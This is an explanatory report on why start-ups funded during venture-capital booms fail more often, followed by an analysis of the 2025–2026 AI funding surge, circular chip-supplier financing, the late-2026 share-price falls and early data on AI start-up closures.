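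Among start-ups that went public, those funded in busy quarters were worth 88% more at IPO, on average, than those funded in quiet quarters. But they had also raised more money before listing, an average of $51 million compared with $32 million. Their value at IPO was about $7.40 for each dollar raised, only 18% more than the roughly $6.30 for companies from quiet quarters.

Some companies also happened to list when share prices were high. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that, after allowing for the year of the IPO, the company's revenue and the money it had raised, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of activity added $54 million to its value, or about 17% of the average. A gain of that size would have offset the extra failures if the number of winners had stayed the same, but probably not with fewer winners. The researchers did not have the data to calculate investors' returns.

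### Five explanations and what each predicts

Several explanations of what goes wrong in a boom are consistent with a higher failure rate. They make different predictions about the companies that succeed and about who invested in the ones that failed.

| Explanation | Companies that succeed | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Investors back worse companies | Worth no more than usual | Ordinary or weaker patents |
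| Investors back riskier companies | Worth more than usual | Younger companies, more influential patents |
| Inexperienced investors enter | Unchanged for established investors | Established investors' failure rates stay the same |
| Rivals crowd the same market | Often worth less, because they share the customers | Failures cluster in fashionable industries |
| The next round disappears | Mostly those that raised money in time | Good companies close along with bad ones |

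### Larger successes as well as more failures

Lower standards among investors would not alone explain why the few successes from busy quarters were worth more than usual at IPO, even compared with companies that listed in the same year. These successes had also filed more patents in the three years after their first funding, and later patents cited theirs more often. The median company was worth more too, so the higher values did not depend on a few very large companies. The pattern was similar across all known exits above $50 million, including acquisitions.

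Investors also seem to have accepted more risk at the outset. In busy quarters, they backed slightly younger companies, and fewer investors took part in each company's first funding round.

This evidence counts against the idea that booms only make investors careless. But just 11% of the start-ups reached an IPO, and the patent results cover only those companies, so they don't show that the start-ups that failed were ambitious experiments too.

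### Experienced investors had the same problem

One common explanation is that booms attract new investors who put in a lot of money with poor judgement. If these newcomers caused the extra failures, established investors should have been no more likely to back a start-up that later failed in a busy quarter than in a quiet one.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each investor's deals in busy quarters with the same investor's deals in quiet ones. The effect on failure was about the same as when they compared deals across investors. When activity doubled, the chance of failure rose by about 9 percentage points among investors that had made at least five investments in the previous two years, and by almost 10 among the rest. The difference between the two groups is small enough to be chance.

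Investors' experience mattered more for the successes than for the failures. Among companies backed by experienced investors, a doubling in investment activity went with an IPO value about 18% higher. Among those backed by less experienced investors, the increase was about 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The less experienced investors therefore had the extra failures of a boom without the larger successes, and the researchers suspect that only experienced investors made money from their riskier investments.

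### Using buyout funds to isolate the effect of money

A promising new technology can attract a lot of money and also be unusually risky. The railways or the internet might have produced many failures no matter how investors had funded them. Janeway and colleagues cite research on 46 new products, from cars to penicillin, in which a rush of new companies led to a shakeout. Most of these products reached the market before venture capital existed as an industry. One explanation is that companies try different designs until customers settle on one, and the companies making the others have to leave the market.

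To isolate the effect of money, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf needed something that changed the amount of venture investment without changing the investment opportunities. They used fundraising by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and endowments often set aside one sum for private equity, which includes both buyout and venture funds. When they increase that sum, venture funds get more to invest, whether or not there are better start-ups to back.

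For each quarter, the researchers measured how much money buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier, because venture funds take a few years to invest their money. They used that amount to predict how many start-ups would receive their first funding, then compared failure rates with the predicted number instead of the actual one. This should remove the part of a boom that comes from exciting technology.

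With this method, a doubling in activity raised the chance of failure by about 10.5 percentage points, compared with 9.5 in the plain regression. When the researchers also compared each investor only with itself, the increase was 8.5 points, compared with 9.3 in the plain regression. These estimates are all within the margin of error of one another, so an increase in money seems to raise failures about as much as a boom does overall.

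The method assumes that buyout fundraising is connected to start-ups' later failures only through the amount of venture investment, which the data cannot fully test. Low interest rates could violate this assumption by making it easier for buyout funds to raise money and also making investors everywhere more willing to take risks. The business cycle could also violate it if buyout funds tend to raise the most money a few years before a recession.

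More money also raises start-ups' valuations. Janeway and colleagues cite an estimate for 1987 to 1995 that doubling the money committed to venture funds raised valuations by 7% to 20%. Higher valuations reduce investors' returns, but they don't by themselves make a company fail. More money leads to more failures only if it changes which companies get funded or how investors supervise them. Janeway and colleagues suggest that both happen, because investors competing for popular start-ups agree to give founders more control.

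### Crowded markets

*Short-Term America Revisited?* (Gompers and Lerner, 2003) argues that venture funds in a boom often back companies that are too similar. For example, nineteen makers of computer disk drives received venture money, and two-thirds of the investments came in 1982 and 1983. Industry sales had grown from $27 million in 1978 to $1.3 billion in 1983, so the enthusiasm had some basis. But between October 1983 and December 1984, the average listed disk-drive company lost 68% of its value, and investors abandoned many disk-drive companies that had not yet gone public.

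In the early 1990s, funds backed dozens of biotechnology companies that were taking similar approaches to the same disease. In the dot-com boom, they backed nine online sellers of pet food. If each of those nine had planned to win a quarter of the market, at least five would have missed their targets, even if all nine had been well run. Investors seem to have valued each company as though it had no competitors.

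Crowding also raises costs. Gompers and Lerner describe rivals duplicating each other's research, outbidding each other for staff and suing over patents.

Too much money reaches these markets partly because limited partners respond slowly. Most venture funds raise money only every two or three years and then take several more to invest it. After the stock market crash of 1987, many institutions wanted to put less into venture funds, but the amount they put in kept rising until the end of 1989. Money can therefore keep coming after the best opportunities have gone.

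Gompers and Lerner studied the effect of venture investment on innovation in twenty American manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992. They estimated how much it increased the number of patents, after allowing for companies' own research spending. They counted each industry in each year as one case, and the effect was about 15% smaller in the hottest 1% of cases.

That result is uncertain because it rests on only five or six cases, the hottest 1% of 560 (20 industries over 28 years), and the study stops before the dot-com boom. The result is compatible with Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's finding of better patents, because they looked only at start-ups that succeeded. If investors fund nine similar companies in a boom and one produces an excellent patent, that company looks more innovative than usual, even though the money as a whole has achieved less.

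### When the next round disappears

Financing risk is the danger that a start-up cannot raise its next round even though its prospects have not worsened. In October 2008, as the financial crisis spread, Douglas Leone of Sequoia Capital warned a colleague that any company without at least a year's cash was in trouble.

*Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) presents a mathematical model of how investors respond to this danger. Few investors can fund a start-up until it is profitable, so each has to guess whether others will invest later. If they expect others to stay away, a good company may not be worth funding now. Investors can reduce this risk by giving the company more money at the start, but they then lose the option of stopping after a bad result.

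An invented example shows why this hurts the most novel companies. Two start-ups each need $2 million to run a test and, if they pass, another $5 million to finish the product. In the figures for paying everything at the start, a company spends the whole $7 million even if it fails the test.

| | Novel start-up | Safer start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the test | 10% | 50% |
| Value of the finished company | $55 million | $15 million |
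| Expected profit if the next round is certain | $3 million | $3 million |
| Expected profit if the next round has a 30% chance | –$0.5 million | –$0.5 million |
| Expected profit if investors pay everything at the start | –$1.5 million | $0.5 million |

When money is plentiful, the safer company and the novel one are equally attractive to investors. If the next funding round is in doubt, investors can still back the safer company by providing all the money upfront. Doing the same for the novel company would lose money on average, because nine times out of ten they would be paying to finish a product that had already failed its test.

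Financing risk can therefore make start-ups fail more often in two ways. In a boom, investors expect later rounds to be available, so they back more novel companies, most of which fail their tests. If the boom ends early, some of the companies that passed will also close for lack of funding.

The model also predicts that investors will avoid novel companies in a downturn. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) compared patents from venture-backed companies with all other American patents between 1976 and 2017. A patent from a venture-backed company was 2.5 times as likely as an average patent to be among the most-cited 1% in normal times, but only twice as likely in recessions. The decline came entirely from young companies.

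Early-stage deals fell by about 30% in recessions, while late-stage deals showed no clear change. Investors kept supporting young companies they had already backed but funded fewer new ones. Individual companies' patents did not get worse in a recession, which suggests investors were choosing different companies.

Howell and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a shortage of good ideas caused the decline. Recessions barely changed most industries' share of deals, although demand for consumer goods should fall more than demand for new drugs. The supply of good ideas is also unlikely to have shrunk as quickly as deals did when the pandemic caused a sudden recession. In the four months after March 4, 2020, weekly early-stage deals were 34% below their level in the previous five months.

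A study by Townsend, cited by Janeway and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that healthy companies lose their funding. After the dot-com crash, venture funds that had invested heavily in information technology were more likely than other funds to stop supporting companies in unrelated fields such as biotechnology. The crash had left these investors short of money, though the biotechnology companies' drugs were as promising as before.

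Funding can stay scarce for years after a boom. Gompers and Lerner found that computer companies raised $1.2 billion by selling shares on the stock market during the boom of 1968 and 1969, but only $201 million from 1973 to mid-1978. Some of these companies had poor plans, but others were working on early forms of personal computing and networking.

*Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation* (Parry, 2025) estimates how many viable companies close this way. Databases rarely record why a start-up failed, so Parry built a model of start-ups searching for investors and fitted it to the funding rounds and exits of American companies first funded between 2005 and 2015. In the model, about 40% of start-ups closed even though they were worth continuing. With funding, half of those would have gone public or found a buyer, raising the share of successful exits from 30% to 50%.

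The 40% figure depends on the model being right, because nobody can observe what a closed company would have achieved. It also compares the real market with an imaginary one in which investors find every good company and founders never hide bad news, and a boom would not create those conditions. Parry's estimate covers good and bad years together, so it does not measure how much of the extra failure after a boom comes from missed funding rounds.

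### Start-ups funded since 2003

*Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* (Bai, 2025) found a similar pattern in newer companies. The study covers about 39,000 venture-backed American start-ups between 2003 and 2018 and compares local markets, each defined as one industry in one metropolitan area. Start-ups that received their first funding in hotter local markets were more likely to fail.

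Bai also needed to separate the effect of more money from the effect of better opportunities. Bai predicted investment in each local market from how much its usual investors were investing in the rest of the country, without using buyout funds. Suppose a fund that has long backed software companies in Denver starts investing more everywhere else. Denver will probably get more money too, even if its start-ups are no better than before.

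Most of the study concerns employees, whose jobs were less secure in hot markets. A doubling of local venture deals raised the chance that a new employee would leave within two years by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 41%. The result held when Bai left out jobs that began within three years before an acquisition or IPO, so successful exits do not explain the departures.

These job comparisons are between markets in the same year, so a nationwide crash cannot easily explain the differences. A crash would affect hot and cold markets together, although it might affect the hot ones more.

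The start-ups of the 2021 boom are too young for a full count of failures, but Carta's data show how many raised another round. Carta's *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* reports that 32.6% of start-ups that raised seed money in the last quarter of 2019 had reached a Series A two years later. The figure was similar for those seeded in the first quarter of 2021, at 32.9%, according to Carta's *Raising Series A Is Still Immensely Difficult in 2025*. By the third quarter of 2025, no group seeded after the third quarter of 2021 had reached 30%.

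Market conditions when a start-up needed its next round seem to have mattered more than conditions when it started. Walker, in *Only 24 Percent of 2022 Seed Startups Have Reached Series A*, reports that reaching a Series A was hardly easier for companies seeded after the boom ended. They should have done better if the boom had simply led investors to choose riskier companies. Walker (2025), in *Seed Cohorts From 2024 Showing Better Series A Graduation*, found that start-ups seeded in 2024 were reaching a Series A slightly faster than those seeded in 2023.

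Walker reports in *What Happens to Series A Startups After They Raise* that more than 1,000 companies that raised a Series A on Carta in 2021 have raised nothing since. Some may no longer need to.

Booms may also have become less favourable to experiments. Janeway and colleagues cite evidence that as money for late-stage companies increased after 2014, the number of start-ups raising early rounds fell. One explanation is that a few large funds controlled the late-stage money and put it into bigger rounds rather than more rounds. That would have given early investors a reason to back the same few start-ups instead of many competing ideas.

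### Explanations that are hard to separate

The data rule out new investors as the main cause of the extra failures, because experienced investors had them too. They also make it unlikely that investors simply chose worse companies. But a boom can produce both more failures and larger successes either because every start-up is a little riskier or because investors fund some excellent companies and many hopeless ones. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a measure of each company's quality at its first funding round, which investors themselves struggle to judge.

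The effect of crowding is also hard to isolate, because Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf counted all the start-ups funded in a quarter, not just those competing for the same customers. A pet-food website with too many rivals and a medical device with untested technology each added one to the count.

The two explanations that are hardest to separate are that investors choose riskier companies in a boom and that those companies face a worse market afterwards. Quarters with heavy investment often come shortly before a bust, so a start-up funded at the peak may be riskier than usual and also need its next round when money is scarce. Townsend's study of biotechnology companies shows that a bust can cut off funding to healthy start-ups, while Bai's comparisons within a single year suggest that a nationwide bust does not fully explain the failures. Neither study gives the share of failures due to each cause.

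## Money in the AI wave and the share-price falls of late 2026

AI start-ups raised $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of the world's venture capital, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. In 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, their share was 30%.

That share doubled partly because investment in other start-ups fell from more than $540 billion in 2021 to $168 billion in 2025. AI start-ups raised $257.3 billion in 2021, almost as much as in 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, identifies AI companies partly by searching their descriptions for keywords. Some of the increase in share may therefore come from companies that began describing themselves as AI companies, much as others once added "dotcom" to their names.

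The big jump in venture investment came in 2026. The research firm PitchBook (2026) counted $412.7 billion invested in American start-ups in the first half of the year, more than in any previous full year, and 86% of it went to AI companies. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, puts the total for the first nine months at $515.8 billion in the United States and $698 billion worldwide.

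### A few enormous rounds

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic together raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026. That was more than half of the American total and about 43% of the record $510 billion that start-ups raised worldwide (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*). In the first quarter, OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic raised $30 billion, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026). Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI's round was more than three times as large as all venture investment worldwide in 2009.

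The announced size of a round can overstate the new money. Anthropic's $65 billion round included $15 billion that investors had already committed. PitchBook also warns that the valuation a company announces usually reflects the highest price anyone paid in the round, and some investors may have paid less.

Venture fundraising was also becoming more concentrated. In the first quarter, five firms raised 73.1% of all new commitments from limited partners, according to PitchBook (2026).

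By the third quarter, the money had spread out a little. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) cites data from Crunchbase, a start-up database, showing that AI companies raised $102 billion of the $159 billion invested worldwide. A record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each, but the largest rounds were only $5 billion. Half of the money went to companies founded since 2022.

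### What was left for other start-ups

The table uses PitchBook's figures for the United States. The amounts for other start-ups, and for smaller rounds in 2024 and 2025, are calculated from PitchBook's totals and percentages.

| US venture investment ($ billion) | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI start-ups | 121 | 116 | 209 | 356 |
| All other start-ups | 237 | 99 | 110 | 57 |
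| Rounds under $100 million, AI or not | – | 94 | 106 | 51 |

The share of money raised in rounds under $100 million fell from 44% in 2024 to 12.5% in the first half of 2026. But these rounds still raised $51 billion in that half-year, about the same pace as in 2025. Fundraising by companies outside AI also held nearly steady, although at less than half the 2021 rate. The giant rounds seem to have added money to the market rather than taken it from other companies.

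Even so, smaller companies found it hard to get from seed funding to a Series A. Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, reports an analysis of PitchBook data by the investment firm DataTribe. The number of seed rounds in the third quarter was the highest in about three years, while the number of Series A rounds had stayed roughly flat since early 2025. Founders used to think they needed about $1 million in annual subscription revenue to raise a Series A. DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong Series A closer to $3 million. This resembles the Series A crunch of 2012, when the number of seed rounds also grew faster than the number of Series A rounds.

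PitchBook estimates that 5,674 American companies raised their first venture money in the first half of 2026, a pace that would set an annual record. That makes 2026 a hot market as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use the term, and in their data, start-ups first funded in such periods failed more often. Seed funding on Carta fell in the same six months, so the data are mixed on whether it was a good time to start a company.

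Investors also paid far more for AI companies than for others at the same stage. In the first half of 2026, the median American AI company raising a Series A had a valuation of $83 million before the new money, compared with $44 million for other companies. At Series D and later, the median was $4.25 billion for AI companies and $644 million for others. Prices were highest for companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that others use to build products. Their median Series A valuation was about $300 million in Carta's data for the first quarter.

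A high price is a problem if growth later disappoints, as many companies from the 2021 boom discovered. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that shares in American start-ups that last raised money in 2021 were selling at a 59.1% discount to their price in that round.

### Who is paying

Ordinary venture funds could not have paid for rounds of this size by themselves. OpenAI's $122 billion round was larger than SoftBank's entire Vision Fund. Much of the rest of the money came from technology companies that sell to AI developers. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts corporate investors' share of the value of American AI deals at 87.9%. That figure probably includes the full value of every round a corporation joined, so the corporations' own contribution would have been smaller.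 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, bought more than $40 billion of shares in AI companies in the first four months of 2026.

Governments with oil money have also invested. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, joined OpenAI, SoftBank and the software and cloud company Oracle in Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres (Smith, 2025, *Everyone’s wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*).

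The large cloud companies pay for many data centres from their own profits, so this spending does not appear in venture totals. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent about $115 billion on buildings and equipment in its 2026 financial year, mostly for AI.

Lenders supply much of the rest. The bank Morgan Stanley expects companies to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 (Minevich, 2026, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*). By comparison, AI start-ups worldwide raised about $496 billion from investors in the first nine months of 2026. Unlike a venture fund, a lender has no big winner to make up for its losses.

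### A circular deal, step by step

Some of this money comes from suppliers that invest in their own customers, which then use it to buy the suppliers' products.

Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI developer. The developer spends all the money on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, just as it would if the developer had used its own money. But the chipmaker's cash has fallen by $3 billion, because it paid $10 billion for the shares and $3 billion to make the chips, and got $10 billion back.

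| Effect on the chipmaker | Customer uses its own money | Chipmaker funds the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported sales | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Profit on the chips | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Change in cash | +$7 billion | –$3 billion |
| Shares in the customer | None | $10 billion on paper |
| Overall result if the customer later fails | +$7 billion | –$3 billion |

In effect, the chipmaker has exchanged chips that cost it $3 billion for shares with a stated value of $10 billion. If the developer does well, that could be a very good deal. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses a customer and its $10 billion stake, which wipes out the $7 billion profit and leaves it $3 billion worse off.

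The effect on share prices can be much larger than the deal itself. If investors expect the sale to recur every year and value the chipmaker at 20 times its annual profit, the $7 billion of profit adds $140 billion to its market value, although nobody outside the circle has bought anything.

Such deals are not necessarily a bad sign. If the developer uses the chips to sell services to paying customers, it can buy the next batch from its own revenue, and the chipmaker's money has only helped it start sooner. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer can pay for its own chips until the chipmaker stops funding it.

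A supplier can also support its customers with guarantees instead of cash. Minevich reports that Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data-centre campus in Ohio built for OpenAI, an Nvidia customer. If OpenAI stopped paying the rent, Nvidia could owe the money just as it lost a major buyer of its chips. Nvidia also agreed to buy, through 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fails to sell.

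Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, is part of a similar circle. Zitron, citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft's AI revenue in its 2026 financial year was about $34 billion, of which $24.1 billion came from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning its current rate of sales extended over a full year, was $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The Chinese newspaper article *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that this was almost unchanged from two months before and nearly 20% below the company's expectation for the fourth quarter, which would therefore have been about $62 billion. People familiar with the matter blamed a lukewarm response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

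Even so, OpenAI's sales had grown very quickly. Smith gives annualised revenue of around $6 billion at the start of 2025 and a forecast of $20 billion for the end of the year. If OpenAI met that forecast, its revenue grew two and a half times over the next eleven months.

OpenAI's costs are also very large. It accounted for about $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in one quarter, equal to about four-fifths of the $12.5 billion OpenAI takes in each quarter at a rate of $50 billion a year. It has also promised Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle more than $718 billion in future business. Spread evenly over seven years, that would be about $103 billion a year, twice its current revenue.

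In September 2026, 43.8% of the businesses that the payments company Ramp tracks were paying Anthropic, compared with 40.6% for OpenAI, according to Dominguez. More businesses were buying AI, but their spending on it was levelling off. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had more than $895 billion in spending commitments, including more than $435 billion that it cannot cancel.

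Neither company had shown that it could make a lasting profit. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had one profitable quarter, but attributes it to unusually heavy use and subsidies from Elon Musk.

### Comparison with 2000

| | Internet boom, around 2000 | AI boom, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Many listed companies had little or none | About $50 billion a year at OpenAI |
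| Profit | Rare among dot-coms | Large at Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, but not established at OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Debt | Dot-coms mostly spent shareholders' money, while telecoms companies borrowed to lay cables | Nearly $570 billion of new AI-related debt expected in one year |
| Stock-market listings | 44 venture-backed internet companies in one quarter of 1999 | 34 companies of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026 |

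The leading AI companies have far more revenue than the dot-coms did. Smith mentions theGlobe.com, whose shares rose 606% on their first day of trading although, unlike OpenAI, it had no income beyond its investors' money.

The comparison with telecoms companies is less reassuring. They laid more than 80 million miles of fibre-optic cable across the United States, encouraged by a claim from WorldCom, one of the largest of them, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would have grown almost 160-fold in two years, but it was actually doubling about once a year, which meant a fourfold increase. Four years after the crash, 85% to 95% of the fibre was still unused. Demand for the internet was growing fast, but suppliers had built for an unsustainable growth rate.

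AI companies risk the same mistake if they sign contracts on the assumption that revenue will keep more than doubling every year. They would also be left with less valuable equipment. Unused fibre was still useful years later, when traffic caught up, but an idle AI chip soon loses value because newer ones do the same work more cheaply.

Fewer young companies are listed than in 2000, so a fall in share prices affects start-ups less directly. Investors then could sell shares in hundreds of small dot-coms, while in 2026 they can mainly sell shares in suppliers such as Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave. Most start-ups have no daily share price. OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027, according to Huxiu.

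### From Nvidia's record to December 4

Interest rates were rising before share prices fell, as they had been in 1999 and 2000. In the third quarter of 2026, the Federal Reserve raised its rate for the first time in about three years, which was especially hard on companies that had borrowed to build data centres. In October, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 passed 16%. The yield is the annual return to someone who buys at the current market price, so it rises when selling pushes that price down. Minevich cites a Reuters estimate that CoreWeave had a nearly 63% chance of defaulting within five years, or about 18% a year.

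Dominguez summarises an analysis by the newsletter Newcomer, which found that CoreWeave's business needed to borrow at about 6%. On $10 billion of new debt, a rate of 16% instead of 6% would add $1 billion of interest a year. In the same month, Firmus, another data-centre company, withdrew an IPO that it had hoped would value it at $30 billion.

Nvidia's shares reached a record on October 6 and then fell for weeks. In early November, the Nasdaq dropped by as much as 3% in a day, and several makers of AI hardware lost more than 10%. On November 12, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after 33 years, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. By mid-November, Nvidia had lost nearly $2 trillion in market value, more than 30% of its peak.

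Anthropic went public on November 19, during the share-price falls. A week earlier, Marcus had written that the company once hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion and would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. But by December 4, its shares had risen for seven trading days in a row and were at a record high.

That day was bad for almost every other AI company. According to *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, Nvidia would be late with its quarterly financial filing, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue target. The Nasdaq fell 2.4% and the broader S&P 500 index 1.5%. An index of chip companies lost 6.4%, and Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years.

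### Nvidia's own problems and doubts about AI spending

Some of the fall had little to do with demand for AI. When Nvidia confirmed its filing would be late, it disclosed a material weakness in its financial controls, a flaw serious enough that a large error in the accounts could go unnoticed. It said senior managers had failed to set the right example and had not reported relationships as company policy required. The day before, members of Congress had questioned Huang about an affair with a woman whom US officials have accused of having ties to Chinese intelligence. Investors can no longer rely on the accounts as fully, although the weakness doesn't mean the accounts are wrong.

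The share prices of Nvidia's competitors help separate the two causes. A late filing at Nvidia should not hurt a rival chipmaker, and might bring it some customers.

| Company | Share price on December 4 |
|---|---|
| Arm (chip designs) | Down over 10% |
| AMD (chips) | Down over 8% |
| Nvidia (chips) | Down almost 8% |
| Intel (chips) | Down over 7% |
| Microsoft (software and cloud) | Down over 3% |
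| Anthropic (AI developer) | Up over 4% |

AMD fell at least as much as Nvidia, so most of that day's drop probably came from doubts about how much AI companies will spend on chips. CoreWeave's bonds had reached distressed prices a month before Huang resigned, which suggests that lenders were already worried about AI spending.

The two causes are partly connected, though, because Nvidia finances so many of its customers. Marcus argues that Nvidia's new leadership may be less willing to make huge bets on them. If so, a governance problem at one company could leave several others short of money, even if AI users keep buying as much as before.

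Anthropic's rise is hard to reconcile with a general loss of confidence in AI. Investors may have decided that customers were moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. That would be good for Anthropic but bad for Oracle, which has built its plans around OpenAI.

### The argument over whether AI is a bubble

Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might disappoint financially. In Marcus's view, the developers all train similar models on similar data, so none can keep a lead for long and they have to compete on price, while each generation of models costs more to develop. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reportedly cost $10 billion. OpenAI's slow autumn fits this argument, since one disappointing model stalled its sales.

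Marcus admits he was wrong about the timing, because high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. An investor who followed his warnings from 2023 would have missed most of the boom, though he could still be right about how it ends.

Zitron, who sells a newsletter about the finances of what he calls the AI bubble, focuses on contracts. Citing a November report from the Federal Reserve, he writes that the largest technology companies have more than $3 trillion in obligations that don't appear as debt in their accounts. About $1 trillion is for leases that have not started. The other $2 trillion is for guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer must pay even if it doesn't use what it ordered. The cloud companies signed many of these deals expecting revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic, which together account for more than $1 trillion of the future business that Amazon,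 Google, Microsoft and Oracle have reported. If either developer cannot pay, the cloud companies still owe their landlords and suppliers.

Zitron's grand total of $4.6 trillion is too high because it counts some spending twice. He adds OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises to the $3 trillion, but if OpenAI promises to pay Oracle and Oracle uses that money to rent a data centre, the same money is in both figures. His argument about the dependence on two customers is stronger and does not rely on this total.

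Optimists can point first to sales. If OpenAI's revenue keeps growing at its 2026 rate for two more years, it will pass $300 billion a year, and the company could afford the $103 billion annual bill in the earlier example. The largest builders of data centres are also among the world's most profitable companies, so they could survive a write-off that would have bankrupted a telecoms company in 2001. Microsoft got only about 7% of its 2026 revenue from OpenAI, although the share had risen to 11% by the latest quarter.

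In PitchBook's mid-year report, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan attributes the concentration of money in AI to the industry's large capital needs and the broad effects investors expect it to have. Chambless also notes that successful large IPOs tend to make it easier for other companies to list. J.P. Morgan has an interest in this view because it earns fees from IPOs, and Chambless wrote before the autumn falls. Anthropic's strong start on the stock market is still the kind of success Chambless had in mind.

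The two sides disagree less about the technology than about how fast revenue will grow. OpenAI could meet its commitments if revenue grew at the 2026 rate, but not at the rate of October and November, when sales barely moved. Two months are too few to show which rate is the better guide to future growth, especially if a better model could revive sales.

AI could also succeed while most of its investors lose money. PitchBook warns that even if AI succeeds, a few companies will take most of the returns, so many of the companies funded at high prices will disappoint. Minevich similarly expects AI to benefit the economy greatly, but also expects a wave of distressed data-centre projects between 2028 and 2031.

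### Venture funding by early December

Minevich also sees a steep fall in AI funding, from $239.1 billion worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 to $103.3 billion in the third, but there is no decline when the largest rounds are excluded. The table leaves out rounds by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI company, which raised $20 billion in the first quarter.

| 2026 | All AI funding | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Other AI companies |
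|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $239 billion | $172 billion | $67 billion |
| Second quarter | $153 billion | $65 billion | $88 billion |
| Third quarter | $103 billion | No round of this size | $103 billion |

The figures come from different databases, so the last column is approximate. Still, funding for most AI companies seems to have grown until the end of September, just before Nvidia's shares peaked.

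American start-ups raised $20.83 billion in October 2026, 25% less than in September but 71% more than a year earlier, according to AlleyWatch's *The October 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026). European funding nearly doubled in November to €11.9 billion, although the number of deals fell. Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026) attributes the increase to a single $5 billion round for Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs.

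In New York, by contrast, start-up funding fell from a record $4.94 billion in October (AlleyWatch, 2026) to $1.02 billion in November (AlleyWatch, 2026). Three companies had raised 73% of October's total. Without them, funding fell from about $1.3 billion to $1 billion, which is well within the normal variation for one city.

Venture funding had not clearly reacted by early December. Investors often agree on a round weeks before the company announces it, so a clear reaction by then would have been surprising. After the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, venture-backed internet companies kept going public for two more quarters before the IPOs stopped. A similar delay after Nvidia's October peak would last until the spring of 2027.

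Investment could fall sooner after a crash this time because suppliers provide so much of the money. In early 2026, Nvidia was buying about $10 billion of shares in AI companies a month, equal to almost half of what all American start-ups raised in October. A venture fund with committed money can keep investing for years after a crash, but a company whose shares have fallen can stop investing at once.

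## How many AI start-ups have survived so far

AI companies raised 86% of American venture money in the first half of 2026 but made up only 14.4% of the closures that SimpleClosure handled in those months. Their share of closures had already fallen from 17.7% two years earlier to 15.9% in the firm's December 2025 report. These figures do not yet show whether AI start-ups are unusually likely to survive.

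The amount of money raised is a poor guide to the number of companies. OpenAI and Anthropic alone raised about 61% of the AI total, but if both had closed, they would have added only two closures to the count. Among the firm's customers, a fair test would compare AI's share of closures with its share of all start-ups of the same age.

The number of AI closures can also rise while their share of all closures falls. If SimpleClosure's total had doubled in two years, a drop in the AI share from 17.7% to 14.4% would still mean 63% more AI closures. The firm's report is inconsistent about whether the number fell. It describes the half-year as having the fewest AI closures in the firm's history, but attributes the falling share to growth in other closures rather than a drop in AI ones.

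### Most AI start-ups still have money

The AI companies that closed had a median age of 2.30 years, compared with 3.78 for the non-AI companies that closed. This difference does not mean that AI companies fail faster, because most AI start-ups opened after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and few could have reached the age of four by mid-2026.

Start-ups that fail usually close about 27 months after their last funding round, so those that raised their last round in the first half of 2026 would close between the spring and autumn of 2028. SimpleClosure expects the AI start-ups now spending their first funding to succeed or fail over the next two to three years.

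The firm also reports that AI companies closed with a median of $30,000 in the bank, compared with $13,000 for other companies, and suggests that AI founders are shutting down before the money runs out. But the difference is tiny, because a start-up that spends $100,000 a month would use up $30,000 in nine days.

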